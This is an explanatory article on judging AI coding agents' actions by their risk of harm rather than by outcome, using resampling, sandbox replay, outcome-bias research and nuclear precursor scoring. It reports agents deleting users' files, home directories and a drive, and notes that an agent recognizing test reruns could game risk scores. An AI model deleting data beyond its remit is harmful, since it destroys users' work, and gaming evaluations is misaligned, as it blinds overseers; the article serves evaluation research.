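# Scoring AI agents' actions by their risk of harm: resampling and sandbox replay

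## What does it mean to judge an action by its risk?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a shell, a database or an email account. Judging one of its actions by risk means asking how likely the action was to cause harm, given what the agent had seen when it acted, regardless of what happened afterwards. A common alternative is to inspect the files or the database after the agent has finished and judge the action by any damage found. The two methods often agree, but luck can make them disagree. An agent might delete something without checking it and happen to lose only junk, or it might check everything it could and still do damage.

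### Agents, trajectories and sandboxes

An agent's model reads the task and then works in a loop, issuing a tool call, reading the result (the observation) and deciding what to do next. An action is one tool call that can change something outside the model, such as deleting a folder. Reasoning about deleting the folder is not an action. A trajectory is the full sequence of actions and observations in one episode.

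Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers who test agents, separates the trajectory from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. A flight-booking agent may finish by writing that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The guide also recommends running each task several times, because a model's outputs vary from run to run. Any recorded trajectory is therefore one of many that the same agent could have produced from the same start.

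A sandbox is an isolated environment in which an agent's actions are meant to have no effect on real systems. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the sandboxes for Codex, the company's coding agent. In the cloud, Codex runs in its own container with network access off by default. On a user's own machine, the default sandbox restricts file edits to the current workspace, and the user can approve commands that run outside the sandbox. This protects files outside the workspace, but the agent can still delete a folder inside it that the user wanted to keep. Sandboxes are also useful for measuring risk, because a developer can save a sandbox's state as a snapshot, restore it later, run a dangerous command in it again and inspect the damage without harming anyone.

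### Why developers label actions

Developers have to classify an agent's actions as acceptable or unacceptable, or at least score them, for both training and evaluation. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and becomes more likely to do whatever earned the reward, so someone has to decide which attempts to reward. In evaluation, developers want to know before release how often the agent does something it shouldn't.

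OpenAI applied both uses to a single problem with Codex. It noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt data-destroying actions when they found edits the user had made while they were working. During the reinforcement learning of GPT-5.3-Codex, a simulated user therefore kept making conflicting edits, and the model was rewarded for not reverting them. OpenAI built a new evaluation of destructive actions to test whether this had worked, and later ran a destructive-actions evaluation on GPT-5.5.

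Recent models still behave this way. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 goes beyond the user's intent in agentic coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5 did, though at low absolute rates. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that its model Mythos 5 still sometimes engages in "reckless or destructive actions". This can happen without an attacker. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out that safety tests that depend on malicious instructions or booby-trapped tools cannot detect failures in which the request is benign and the agent misjudges the scope of the job.

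Labels often come from the state of the environment at the end of a run. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, compares the files in the original repository with those present after the run, and marks the run if any file is missing that the user didn't ask to delete. This comparison would not detect a file that the agent deleted and then restored. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) builds a hazard into each task and specifies a prohibited effect to check for, such as deletion of protected data.

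The file comparison counts every unrequested deletion, whatever the file was worth, while the result of a check for lost protected data depends on what happened to be in the folder. That dependence is mostly harmless in a benchmark, because the designers put protected data where a blind deletion will hit it. In logs from ordinary use, nobody has planted such data, so the check passes every blind deletion that happened to remove only worthless files.

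One could also grade the steps and ignore the result. In Anthropic's sample test for a refund request, one check requires the agent to have called an identity-verification tool. A similar rule for deletions might require the agent to list a folder's contents before deleting it. Such a rule is easy to apply and would catch some bad habits. But it would also flag an agent for removing a temporary folder it had created a minute earlier, and it would pass an agent that lists a folder full of unique files and then deletes them. Anthropic's guide says that code-based checks in general can be brittle to valid variations. Whether an agent lists a folder first is only loosely related to how likely the deletion was to destroy something that mattered.

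### A folder called old_exports

Suppose a user asks an agent to free some disk space. The agent finds a folder called old_exports and deletes it without looking inside. The folder held only duplicates of files that exist elsewhere, so the user loses no data.

Suppose that in one of every five workspaces that would have looked the same to the agent, such a folder holds the only copy of a file. (This figure is invented to keep the arithmetic easy. In practice, finding the real one is the hard part.) The deletion then carried a 20 percent chance of destroying an only copy, and the good outcome doesn't lower that risk. Over 100 such workspaces, the same command would destroy an only copy in about 20 and do no harm in about 80, and the user in the story happened to have one of the 80.

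The risk depends on both the command and what the agent had seen before issuing it. Suppose the agent first compares every file in old_exports with the files elsewhere on the disk and finds an identical copy of each. It then issues the same delete command on the same folder, with the same result. But the copies exist in all the workspaces that would still look the same to the agent, so the one-in-five chance falls to zero or nearly zero. A developer who looks only at the command, or only at the disk afterwards, cannot tell these two episodes apart.

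Requests as loose as "free some disk space" are not unusual. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) tests coding agents with requests that a benign user might write. It gives "prepare the directory for a clean run" as a realistic instruction that an unsafe agent could read too broadly. OpenAI makes the same observation about "clean the folder", which can lead an agent to run a forced recursive delete.

In real incidents, agents have deleted much more than one folder. A developer asked Google's coding tool Antigravity to clear a project's cache and lost the contents of an entire drive, according to TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized*. In July 2026, Willison (2026) quoted Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI explaining a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Sottiaux said that, most often, the model had tried to set up a temporary folder by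 redefining the variable that holds the location of the user's home directory, and had then deleted the home directory by mistake. This tended to happen when users had given the agent full access and run it without a sandbox.

The risk of a delete command depends on what it could delete, not on what the model was trying to do. Sottiaux called the deletion an "honest mistake", and perhaps it was, but the missing sandbox still increased the risk.

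### Careful and reckless, lucky and unlucky

Decisions can be sorted by how risky they were and results by whether harm followed, which gives four combinations. In the table, "careful" and "reckless" describe the decision, given what the agent had seen and what it could easily have done instead. They don't describe the agent's state of mind.

| | No harm follows | Harm follows |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful decision** | The agent finds an identical copy elsewhere of every file in old_exports, then deletes the folder. The user loses nothing. | The agent makes the same check and deletes the folder. That night the disk with the other copies fails, and the files are gone. |
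| **Reckless decision** | The agent deletes old_exports without looking inside. The folder held only duplicates. | The agent deletes old_exports without looking inside. The folder held the only copy of last year's accounts. |

A label based on outcome is right in the top left and bottom right cells. It is wrong in the other two, because an agent that checked can still cause harm through bad luck, and one that didn't check can avoid harm through good luck.

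One error can be much more common than the other. If one in five blind deletions goes wrong, as assumed above, outcome labels mark 80 of every 100 as acceptable. Suppose that checked deletions go wrong once in 1,000 times, which is also an invented number. Outcome labels would then mark one careful deletion in 1,000 as bad. For actions like this one, nearly all the errors are in the bottom left cell, which holds reckless decisions that nobody notices because nothing broke.

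This is awkward for training, because an agent that skips the check saves a few tool calls, frees the same disk space, and still collects its full reward four times out of five. It also makes evaluation less reliable. A test with a single blind deletion in an ordinary workspace has an 80 percent chance of showing no harm, and five independent tests of this sort will all show no harm about a third of the time (0.8 to the fifth power is roughly 0.33).

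People make the same error when they judge each other's decisions, and psychologists call it outcome bias. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) crosses good and bad decisions with success and failure, much as the table does, to test whether a chance result affects a language model's next choice. Whether an action was permitted is a separate question from its risk or its outcome. If a user has forbidden deletions, even the agent in the top left cell has overstepped, however small the risk.

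### Two ways to estimate the risk, and what they cost

The record of one episode contains only one result, which isn't enough to show that an action had a one-in-five chance of causing harm. To estimate that chance, a developer has to generate other results the action could have had.

Resampling means going back to the point just after the action, letting the agent continue from there many times, and counting how often the episode ends in harm. Sandbox replay means restoring several copies of the environment as it stood just before the action, changing in some of them details that the agent had not checked, running the action in every copy, and counting how often harm follows. A replay of the old_exports deletion would put a file that exists nowhere else into the folder in some of the restored workspaces and run the delete command in all of them. Deciding how many workspaces should contain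 such a file is a separate problem.

A similar kind of resampling has already been applied to moderating chatbot text. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) train a filter to score partial answers by how harmful their likely endings are. They sample several endings for each beginning, have a safety model grade each one, and average the grades. A beginning that usually continues harmlessly gets a low score even if the answer it came from turned out to be unsafe. The filter doesn't assess tool calls, so it is evidence only that the averaging is workable.

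Such estimates have three drawbacks: computation, which is the most obvious, fidelity and exploitation. In their main set-up, Kavumba and colleagues drew 16 endings for each beginning they scored, four from each of four models. On datasets with longer answers, they scored the later beginnings only sparsely to limit computation. Each continuation of an agent's actions is likely to take more computation, since it needs a restored environment and may run through many tool calls before anyone can tell whether harm occurred.

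Fidelity means that a rerun behaves as the real episode would have. The benchmark *SecondChance* (2026), which tests whether agents can recover from errors, shows the work this involves. Its checkpoints store the state of the environment and the history visible to the agent. Before the model may act, the restored copy must pass checks such as comparisons of database values and of hashes (short fingerprints of the stored state). Even so, replaying a finished continuation can diverge from the original, for example at a command that depends on the network. The benchmark then treats any outcome that depends on the divergence as unverified.

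*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for judging a change to a deployed agent before it goes live, states the requirement as an explicit assumption. The restored environment, the agent's context and its remaining budgets must together give the continuation the same probabilities that it would have had live. This is hard to achieve in a copy, and any error directly affects the risk estimate.

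Once a developer trains an agent on the score, the agent may learn to exploit it. Training favours whatever lowers the score, and an agent that can tell it is being tested could lower its score without lowering the risk. Zhao and colleagues count "oversight cues", signs that the agent is being tested, among the features that make agents hard to assess. They also warn that an agent told about a safety gate may act differently before the gate has stopped anything. An agent that could recognize a rerun might restore the deleted folder from a backup there but not in real workspaces, and its blind deletions would then score as safer than they are.

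## When does the outcome mislead, and when does it inform?

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, ran five experiments in which they told people how a decision had turned out and then asked them to rate the decision or the person who made it. Participants had all the relevant information the decision maker had, including the odds, so the outcome was no further evidence of the decision's quality. Their ratings still changed with the outcome, an effect called outcome bias.

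### One operation, two endings

In the first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). One case described a 55-year-old man who had stopped working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across seven pairs of this kind, the version with the good outcome scored 0.70 points higher on average.

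Each student rated both versions of each case, some distance apart in the questionnaire. Many remembered their first answer and repeated it, which probably reduced the difference between the two ratings. Baron and Hershey also asked the last eight students whether the outcome ought to count. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the seven had still rated the successes higher. Four of the eight wrongly believed that they had ignored the outcome.

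The third experiment used gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel, so participants had much less reason to suspect that the decision maker knew something they didn't, as the students may have suspected of the physician. A man could take $200 for certain or an 80 percent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated the choice to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Their ratings also depended on the result of a gamble he turned down. They rated taking the certain $200 at 15.1 when they learned that the gamble would have lost, and 9.3 when they learned that it would have won.

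In the fourth experiment, participants also predicted how competent the physician would be in future, which is closer to what a developer wants from an evaluation. The physician only made the decision, and other staff carried out the procedure. Baron and Hershey excluded the competence ratings of anyone who thought the outcome should count. The remaining participants still rated the physician 3.4 points higher, on a 100-point scale, after a good result. The effect is small, and the participants were all students filling in questionnaires, but the bias appeared in all five experiments.

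Outcome bias is easy to confuse with hindsight bias, which is an error about probability. Fischhoff (1975) demonstrated hindsight bias in experiments that Baron and Hershey describe. He gave people a scenario, told some of them how it had ended, and asked how probable people who didn't know the ending would think it was. Those who knew the ending named higher probabilities than the uninformed people actually gave.

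A person grading an agent could show hindsight bias or outcome bias. Suppose the grader learns that a blind deletion with a 20 percent chance of harm destroyed the only copy of someone's accounts. A grader with hindsight bias might put the chance of harm at 60 percent. A grader with outcome bias accepts the 20 percent figure but still marks the deletion as worse than an identical one that destroyed nothing. Hiding the result from the grader prevents both errors, while supplying the correct probability prevents only hindsight bias.

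### Lucky escapes

Baron and Hershey's participants judged other people's decisions. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied how people make their own decisions after learning of a near miss. In one task, participants operating a simulated Mars rover had to decide whether to drive on when a storm might disable it. Those who knew that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive than those without that information, because they treated the near misses as successes. Someone supervising an agent could make the same mistake and stop reading its approval requests after ten careless deletions have drawn no complaints.

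Philosophers have long disagreed about whether luck can also change how much blame a person deserves, a problem that Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel named "moral luck" in the 1970s. If two drunk drivers swerve onto the pavement and only one of them kills a pedestrian, most legal systems punish that driver more severely. Some philosophers think both drivers are equally to blame, because neither controlled who was standing there. Others think the driver who killed the pedestrian deserves more blame, because he is responsible for a death. A risk score can be assigned without settling this dispute, because it measures the decision and not what anyone deserves. Baron and Hershey similarly asked about the quality of thinking and avoided the word "responsibility", because it can make sense to punish worse consequences more severely even when the decisions were equally good.

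### Luck in a language model's notes

Outcomes affect language models' judgments too. Guilherme Almeida and colleagues (2024) used language models to repeat a study of how hindsight affects judgments of legal responsibility. According to Nakayashiki's summary, the effects were much larger in the models than in people. The result is dated, since developers have replaced those models.

Nakayashiki's own experiment, reported in a preprint, tests 11 recent models for a less direct effect. Some agents write a lesson after each run and read their lessons before later runs. If a run went badly only by chance, the lesson may let that bad luck influence the next decision.

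The experiment used 256 synthetic worlds, each with an agent that has a recurring task, such as exporting sales records, and two tools that can do it at the same cost. In a log of at least 180 earlier runs of each tool, the better tool succeeded 80 to 93 percent of the time and the worse one 50 to 70 percent. Nakayashiki then scripted one more run in which the agent used either the better tool (a good decision) or the worse one (a bad decision). The outcome was also assigned, as either a success or a temporary error that revealed nothing about the tool. The model wrote a lesson from this run, following instructions from ReasoningBank, a published method for agent memory. A fresh session of the same model then received the log, the result of the previous run and one memory item, and named the tool it would call first.

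When the better tool failed by chance, models that read the lesson from that failure chose the worse tool in 11.6 percent of next runs. The rate was 0.4 percent when an irrelevant fact replaced the lesson, and also when the lesson was written from a success. The log was the same in all three conditions and still showed which tool was better. Models differed widely after reading the failure lesson. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1 percent of the time, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did.

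Some of these choices may have been reasonable. In half of the worlds, the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events. In the other half, a model might sensibly wonder whether the better tool was currently broken. To isolate the lesson's effect, Nakayashiki measured how much more often models chose the worse tool after a reported failure than after a reported success, then subtracted the same difference for models that had read the irrelevant fact. The result was 18.1 percentage points in worlds without the statement and 4.2 points in worlds with it. The smaller figure is the better estimate of plain error, but because the two sets of worlds were different, the gap between the figures doesn't show the effect of the statement itself.

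Lucky successes of the worse tool had almost no effect. Models chose the worse tool again in 0.4 percent of runs with the lesson and 0.3 percent with the irrelevant fact. Nakayashiki reads this as a limit on the size of the effect, not as evidence that lucky successes do no harm. That caution seems right, because these models had a log showing that the worse tool fails in 30 to 50 percent of its runs, while an agent that has just deleted a folder without looking has no log of how such deletions usually turn out.

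Nakayashiki tried two remedies. The first added three sentences to the writing instructions, asking the model to judge whether the decision was sound given what was known before the outcome. This lowered the rate of worse-tool choices after a chance failure from 11.6 to 7.5 percent. The second replaced ReasoningBank's separate instructions for successes and failures with a single instruction that also allowed the model to say that nothing needed to change. The rate fell to 3.1 percent, possibly because the original failure instruction has the model explain why the run failed and how to prevent a repeat, which presupposes a mistake.

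Neither remedy worked for every model. Mistral Large 4 chose the worse tool 16.9 percent of the time with the original instructions, 18.4 percent with the added sentences and 15.2 percent with the single instruction. Every failure was also bad luck by design, so the experiment did not test whether a model that has learned to discount bad luck would still notice a tool that had really broken. The models read one lesson and named a tool, but did not run anything.

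### What outcome labels get wrong, in numbers

Outcome labels mislead even when the grader is unbiased, and how badly depends on the mix of actions in the log. Suppose a developer has logged 20,000 actions (the figures are invented). Of these, 1,000 are reckless deletions with a 20 percent chance of harm each, and 19,000 are careful actions of many kinds with a 1 percent chance each. If harm occurs exactly as often as expected, the labels are as follows.

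| | Labelled harmful | Labelled harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless deletions (20% risk) | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Careful actions (1% risk) | 190 | 18,810 | 19,000 |
| Total | 390 | 19,610 | 20,000 |

As before, the labels mark four in five of the reckless deletions as harmless. They also mark 190 careful actions as harmful, nearly half of all those with that label. Careful actions rarely cause harm, but there are so many of them that they cause almost as many harms as the reckless ones.

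If the developer takes "harmful" to mean "reckless", the labels contain 990 errors, while approving all 20,000 actions without review would produce 1,000. By this count the labels are barely useful, but the count slightly understates their value because they find 200 reckless deletions that blanket approval would miss.

In this example, harm is strong evidence that an action was reckless, but the absence of harm is almost no evidence that it was careful. Before looking at the label, the developer knows that 5 percent of the actions are reckless. That share is 51 percent among actions labelled harmful and 4.1 percent among those labelled harmless.

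The safer the careful actions are, the more reliably a harmful outcome indicates a reckless one. If careful actions had a 0.1 percent risk of harm, only 19 of them would be in the harmful column, and reckless actions would make up 91 percent of it. The harmless column would still contain the same 800 reckless deletions. A developer can reduce both kinds of error by rerunning each action and averaging the results.

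### The case for judging by outcomes

Outcomes are still useful evidence about decisions. In the example, harm is 20 times as likely after a reckless action as after a careful one, and few other signals a developer could check are likely to distinguish the two so sharply. Outcome labels are also right on average. Over enough episodes, an agent that deletes blindly will receive 20 times as many bad labels per action as a careful one, so training that penalizes harm will push in the right direction, though slowly.

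Despite their findings, Baron and Hershey say explicitly that outcomes are most useful when the decision process is hidden. A judge often doesn't know what the decision maker knew, and a bad outcome is then a legitimate clue to it. They write that, without any other information, it is reasonable to suppose at first that a disaster such as a space-shuttle accident came from bad decisions. They add that outcomes are especially valuable when decision makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators about what they knew.

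Agents are easier to inspect than physicians in one respect, because a log can contain the whole trajectory. But the log doesn't show what the model has inferred or what it retains from training, and the model's written reasoning may leave out considerations that influenced it. A grader who scores an agent on its stated reasons relies on the agent's own account. The grader can check whether a file is missing without relying on that account.

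People can also learn probabilities from outcomes. Baron and Hershey give the example of a deck of cards whose colours nobody knows, where each card drawn is evidence about the rest of the deck. Similarly, somebody has to look inside real folders or count real losses to learn how often folders that look disposable contain the only copy of something. A developer who sets up reruns without such counts is guessing how often the copied folders should contain something valuable.

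People don't always learn the right thing from outcomes, however. Baron and Hershey's fifth experiment used two decks, an ordinary one with 26 red and 26 black cards and a "mystery" deck of unknown composition. Red cards paid $20. In some conditions, another student first drew from the mystery deck and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching was a mistake if the first card was red, because that made the mystery deck look better, but sensible if it was black. The student who lost had therefore decided better than the student who won. Yet participants rewarded the winner and overlooked the card's evidence about the deck. After wins, 13 became more willing to let the student choose for them and one became less willing, while after losses, three became more willing and 12 less. The others didn't change.

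Real outcomes also don't depend on a model of the world, so they can include harms that nobody thought to simulate. A rerun can only damage what someone has built into its environment. If an agent deletes a folder that supplies data to a payroll job on another machine, the real episode will show the harm, but the sandbox may not include that job.

Researchers have argued over how far these points go. Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, asked when such judgment is justified. According to Lipshitz (1995), who replied to them in *Judgment by Outcomes*, they criticized research on the subject for failing to establish that judging by outcomes is a bias. Lipshitz objected that their criticism rested on a probabilistic version of "affirming the consequent". The ordinary fallacy infers "this person was reckless" from "reckless people cause harm" and "this person caused harm". The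 probabilistic version concludes only that the person was probably reckless, and whether that follows depends on how many careful people there are and how often they cause harm. With the numbers in the table, the chance that the person was reckless is roughly 50 percent. If careful actions had a 0.1 percent risk of harm, recklessness would be the likely explanation.

The case for scoring actions by their outcomes is strongest when harm is frequent and each instance is tolerable, because a developer can then count enough cases quickly and without much damage. The case is weakest for rare, severe harms, because the developer would have to let too many of them happen before there were enough to count.

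### How the nuclear regulator scores near misses

Core damage at a nuclear plant, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and is partly destroyed, is so rare that a year without any is very weak evidence of how safe the plants were. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore scores "precursors", events that could have led to core damage but didn't. In 1978, a review committee recommended analysing such events. The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor program in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

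The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the procedure. Plant operators must report certain events and faults. Idaho National Laboratory reads 100 to 200 of these reports a year and sets aside about 85 percent of them as unimportant. For each of the others, an NRC analyst may use a probabilistic model of that plant, which contains the sequences of failures that could end in core damage and the probability of each failure.

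The analyst changes the model to match what happened. If outside power failed, its failure now has a probability of 1. Equipment that broke counts as broken, while everything else keeps its usual chance of failing. The analyst also considers how likely the crew was to repair the equipment or restore the lost function in some other way. The model then gives the conditional core damage probability, or CCDP:

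CCDP = P(core damage, given the triggering event and the failures that occurred)

Sometimes equipment is out of order for weeks and nothing happens to put it to the test. The analyst then calculates how much the fault raised the probability of core damage over that period:

ΔCDP = P(core damage in the period, with the equipment out of order) − P(core damage in the period, with the equipment in its usual state)

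An event counts as a precursor if either number is at least one in a million, with an exception for some triggering events. A precursor is "important" at one in 10,000 or higher and "significant" at one in 1,000 or higher. The NRC reports significant precursors to Congress.

The loss of outside power at the Catawba 2 reactor on 6 February 1996 was a significant precursor. A transformer had shorted out during a storm. Both emergency diesel generators started, but the breaker that should have connected one of them to its safety equipment failed to close, and operators needed two hours and 25 minutes to close it. The core was not damaged. This kind of calculation takes the loss of power and the failed breaker as given and treats other events as uncertain, such as whether the other generator keeps running and whether the operators close the breaker in time. The NRC put the probability of core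 damage at 2 × 10⁻³, or one in 500.

South Texas 1 also lost outside power, in July 2024. The reactor shut down automatically, and its emergency generators and backup feedwater pumps started. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) gives this event a score of 4 × 10⁻⁶. Neither event damaged a core, so both would get the same outcome label, but their scores differ by a factor of 500. Some of that gap comes from differences between the plants and their models, so the failed breaker doesn't account for all of it.

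High scores are rare. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* reports that the program's method was applied to 63,005 events and conditions between 1969 and 2005. Only 262 scored above one in a million, and 26 scored above one in 1,000. A few events can also account for most of the risk. The NRC calculated that two of the 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 made up about 65 percent of the total risk. Counting near misses would have given each of those two the same weight as each of the other 72.

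The scores depend on how complete the models are. The models did not all include earthquakes until December 2017, or high winds until 2020. When the NRC described the program in 2024, most models still lacked internal fires, internal floods or both, so analysts have to judge those hazards with rougher methods. Analysts can also miss failures that overlapped in time, because operators don't usually have to report the loss of one of several redundant pieces of equipment, and analysts look back through a plant's other reports for a year at most. Each of these gaps can make an event look safer than it was.

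The threshold for triggering events is also open to criticism, because it varies by plant. It is one in a million or the score that the plant's model gives to a standard loss of cooling, whichever is higher. In March 2024, a transformer fire at the Waterford plant scored 6 × 10⁻⁶. This was below Waterford's threshold of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, so the fire was not a precursor, although the South Texas event was, with a lower score. The rule saves analysts' time, but the resulting list doesn't rank events by risk across plants. Many entries also have no exact score. Eight of the ten precursors for 2024 came from inspection findings, for which the NRC publishes a colour that stands for a range of risk.

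The biggest difficulty in judging decisions is choosing which facts to hold fixed. The NRC includes faults discovered only after the event, such as a generator that had been unable to run for three months without anyone knowing, and equipment that was out of service for routine maintenance, where nobody had done anything wrong. Its score measures how close the plant came to an accident given its actual condition, which the operators may have had no way of knowing. An analyst who treated the deletion of old_exports the same way would open the folder first, find only duplicates, and give the deletion a risk of about zero. To score the agent's decision, the analyst also has to vary the folder's contents, because the agent hadn't looked inside.

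## What exactly is being estimated?

A risk score for the deletion of old_exports has to average over what the folder might have held and what might happen after the deletion, since the agent knew neither. For the score to be meaningful, the scorer has to declare five choices: which hidden states to average over, who acts after the deletion, when to count harm, what to compare the action with, and whether to report a probability, an average loss or a measure of the worst cases. Two developers who choose differently can give the same deletion different scores without either making a mistake.

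### The formula

Call the scored action a, and let h stand for its prefix, which is everything the agent had done and observed up to that point. The expected harm is

R(a | h) = Σₛ P(s | h) × E[harm | s, a, π]

Each s is a possible state of the environment, including the parts the agent hadn't seen. P(s | h) is the proportion of environments in state s among those that would have looked the same to the agent. π is the continuation policy, the agent or rule that the scorer assumes will act after a. Many continuations can follow, because model outputs, network delays and users' replies all vary. E[harm | s, a, π] is the average harm over all of them, starting from state s with action a taken. Σₛ adds up the results for all the states. R is the action's ex ante risk, which a risk score estimates. If the scorer counts harm as 1 and no harm as 0, R is the probability of harm.

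For old_exports, two states are enough. In 80 percent of the workspaces, the folder holds duplicates, and deleting it does no harm. In the other 20 percent, it holds the only copy of a file, and the harm is 1 if nobody can recover the file. So R = 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, whatever the actual folder contains.

Computer scientists have defined blame in nearly the same way. In *Responsibility and blame*, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern define an agent's degree of blame for an outcome as its expected responsibility over the situations it considered possible before acting. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern 2014) gives the example of a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. They all shoot and the prisoner dies. The marksman with the live bullets has responsibility 1 and the other nine have 0, but each of the ten has blame 1/10.

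Their average uses the agent's own beliefs, which would be a bad rule for scoring language models. A marksman who is wrongly certain that he has blanks gets blame 0 even if he fired the fatal shot, and an overconfident model would look safe for the same reason. In the formula above, P(s | h) is a frequency in the world, whatever the model believes. If the agent read a note forty steps earlier saying that old_exports was the only copy, and then disregarded it, the note is still part of h, so the risk is close to 1.

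### Restoring the exact state repeats the luck

Suppose a developer restores a snapshot from just before the deletion and runs the delete command again. The restored folder holds duplicates, as the original did, so the user again loses nothing. However often the developer repeats this, the estimated risk is 0. In a workspace where the folder held the only copy, the same procedure destroys that copy every time and gives an estimated risk of 1. Over 100 workspaces that looked alike to the agent, exact replay would produce about 80 zeros and 20 ones. These estimates are identical to the outcome labels but take much more work to produce.

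The developer has measured E[harm | s, a, π] only for the state that happened to be real and has not averaged it over s.

Sampling new continuations doesn't fix this, because it only varies what happens after the deletion. The agent might empty a recycle bin, or the user might object in time. Such differences matter a great deal when the harm would come later, as when an agent gives a script write access to a live database. But every continuation sampled after the lucky deletion starts in a workspace where the duplicates are safe. To vary the details the agent failed to check, the developer needs perturbed copies, which are restored environments with those details changed.

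The prefix limits what the developer may change. If the agent had listed the file names in old_exports, every copy must show the same names, though the files' contents may differ. If the agent had compared each file with its duplicate, the copies must keep the duplicates too, which leaves the developer little to vary.

Exact replay is still the right tool for an incident investigator who wants to know how close a particular workspace came to damage. The NRC asks the same question about nuclear plants.

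### What the agent could have found out

An agent that doesn't look inside a folder leaves more hidden states possible, including some in which its action would cause harm. Averaging over these states therefore already penalizes the agent for not looking. Should the scorer also judge the agent by what it ought to have known?

Halpern considers a doctor whose patient dies from a drug's side effect. If the doctor didn't know that the drug was dangerous for people with high blood pressure, perhaps he isn't to blame. But Halpern notes that in legal arguments, what the doctor should have known may matter more than what he knew.

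Applying that standard literally to old_exports gives an odd result. The agent should have looked in the folder, where it would have found only duplicates. Given what it should have known, the deletion was safe, so the score is 0 and again depends on luck.

A better method is to keep the average over everything the agent hadn't seen, and compare the action with checking first:

avoidable risk = R(a | h) − R(check, then decide | h)

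An agent that checks old_exports would find duplicates in 80 percent of workspaces and delete the folder. In the other 20 percent it would find an only copy and leave it alone. The checking agent's risk is close to 0, so the avoidable part of the blind deletion's risk is close to 0.2. For the careful agent whose user lost everything when the disk with the other copies failed that night, the avoidable risk is about 0, because no quick check would have predicted the failure unless the disk had been reporting errors.

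The scorer has to define which checks are easy enough to expect of an agent, because the agent could always have checked one more thing. A limit of five read-only commands would be simple to apply. Asking the user is also a check, but it takes the user's attention, and an agent that asks about every temporary file isn't very useful.

Some evidence suggests that agents could often find the missing facts themselves. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) introduces BlackSwan, a procedure that holds back any action that would change the environment. The model states what the action should achieve, lists specific ways the action could be wrong, and tests each one, using read-only calls where it needs new information. In one illustration, an agent splitting a dinner bill has confirmed the amount and the guest list but missed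 a message from a guest cancelling.

They tested BlackSwan on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday requests across nine simulated apps. On its harder tasks, the model Qwen3.5-27B completed 84.7 percent with BlackSwan and 58.4 percent when it executed every action immediately. The best competing method reached 69.8 percent. With the model's extended reasoning switched off, BlackSwan still reached 81.5 percent, so longer thinking alone doesn't explain the gain. These figures measure completed tasks, not avoided harms, and many failed tasks would have hurt nobody. But the model could evidently correct many of its wrong actions before taking them.

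A simpler option is to label each action by whether the agent had grounds for it. *CAST* (2026), a method for training agents that call tools, does this with a set of verifier models, which reject an action if it relies on an unsupported assumption, breaks a rule or uses the wrong tool. Deleting a folder without checking its contents would presumably be rejected for relying on an unsupported assumption, whatever the folder held. The label is binary, though, so an unsupported guess that could destroy a year's accounts gets the same label as one that could misname a file.

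### Who acts next, and when to count

Now suppose that deleted folders go to a recycle bin, which empties at the end of the episode. In the workspaces where old_exports held the only copy of a file, a careful agent taking over after the deletion would notice and restore the file three times out of four. With that agent as the continuation policy, the risk is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. The risk is 0.2 if the original agent carries on and never reviews its deletions, or if nobody acts, because the bin still empties.

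For other actions, assuming that nobody acts afterwards misses the risk. When an agent gives itself permission to edit a live database, the risk comes from what it may do with that permission later. If the episode stops as soon as the permission is granted, no data changes.

The choice of continuation policy should depend on what the developer wants to know. To predict what a deployed agent will do to its users, the developer has to let the same agent continue after the action. To compare single actions taken by different agents, a fixed policy is better, because otherwise a careless agent's later mistakes count against its harmless earlier steps. However, a careful fixed policy may correct an agent's mistakes, which makes the agent look safer than it is if nothing would correct them in deployment.

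The time at which the scorer counts harm can matter as much. Counting it at the moment of deletion gives 0.2 under every continuation policy and requires no continuations, but it treats a file in the recycle bin as lost. Counting at the end of the episode allows for recovery but can miss harm after that, such as a monthly payroll job that fails three weeks later because its input folder is gone.

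### Probability, severity and the worst cases

A probability of harm does not measure how severe the harm would be. The table compares two invented actions. Action A has a 20 percent chance of losing $50 worth of work, and action B has a 0.1 percent chance of losing a dataset worth $10,000.

| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm | 20% | 0.1% |
| Expected loss | $10 | $10 |
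| Average loss in the worst 1% of cases | $50 | $1,000 |

A is far worse by probability, the two tie on expected loss, and B is far worse in the worst cases. The last row shows conditional value at risk (CVaR), which banks and insurers use because the average loss can be small even when a ruinous loss is possible.

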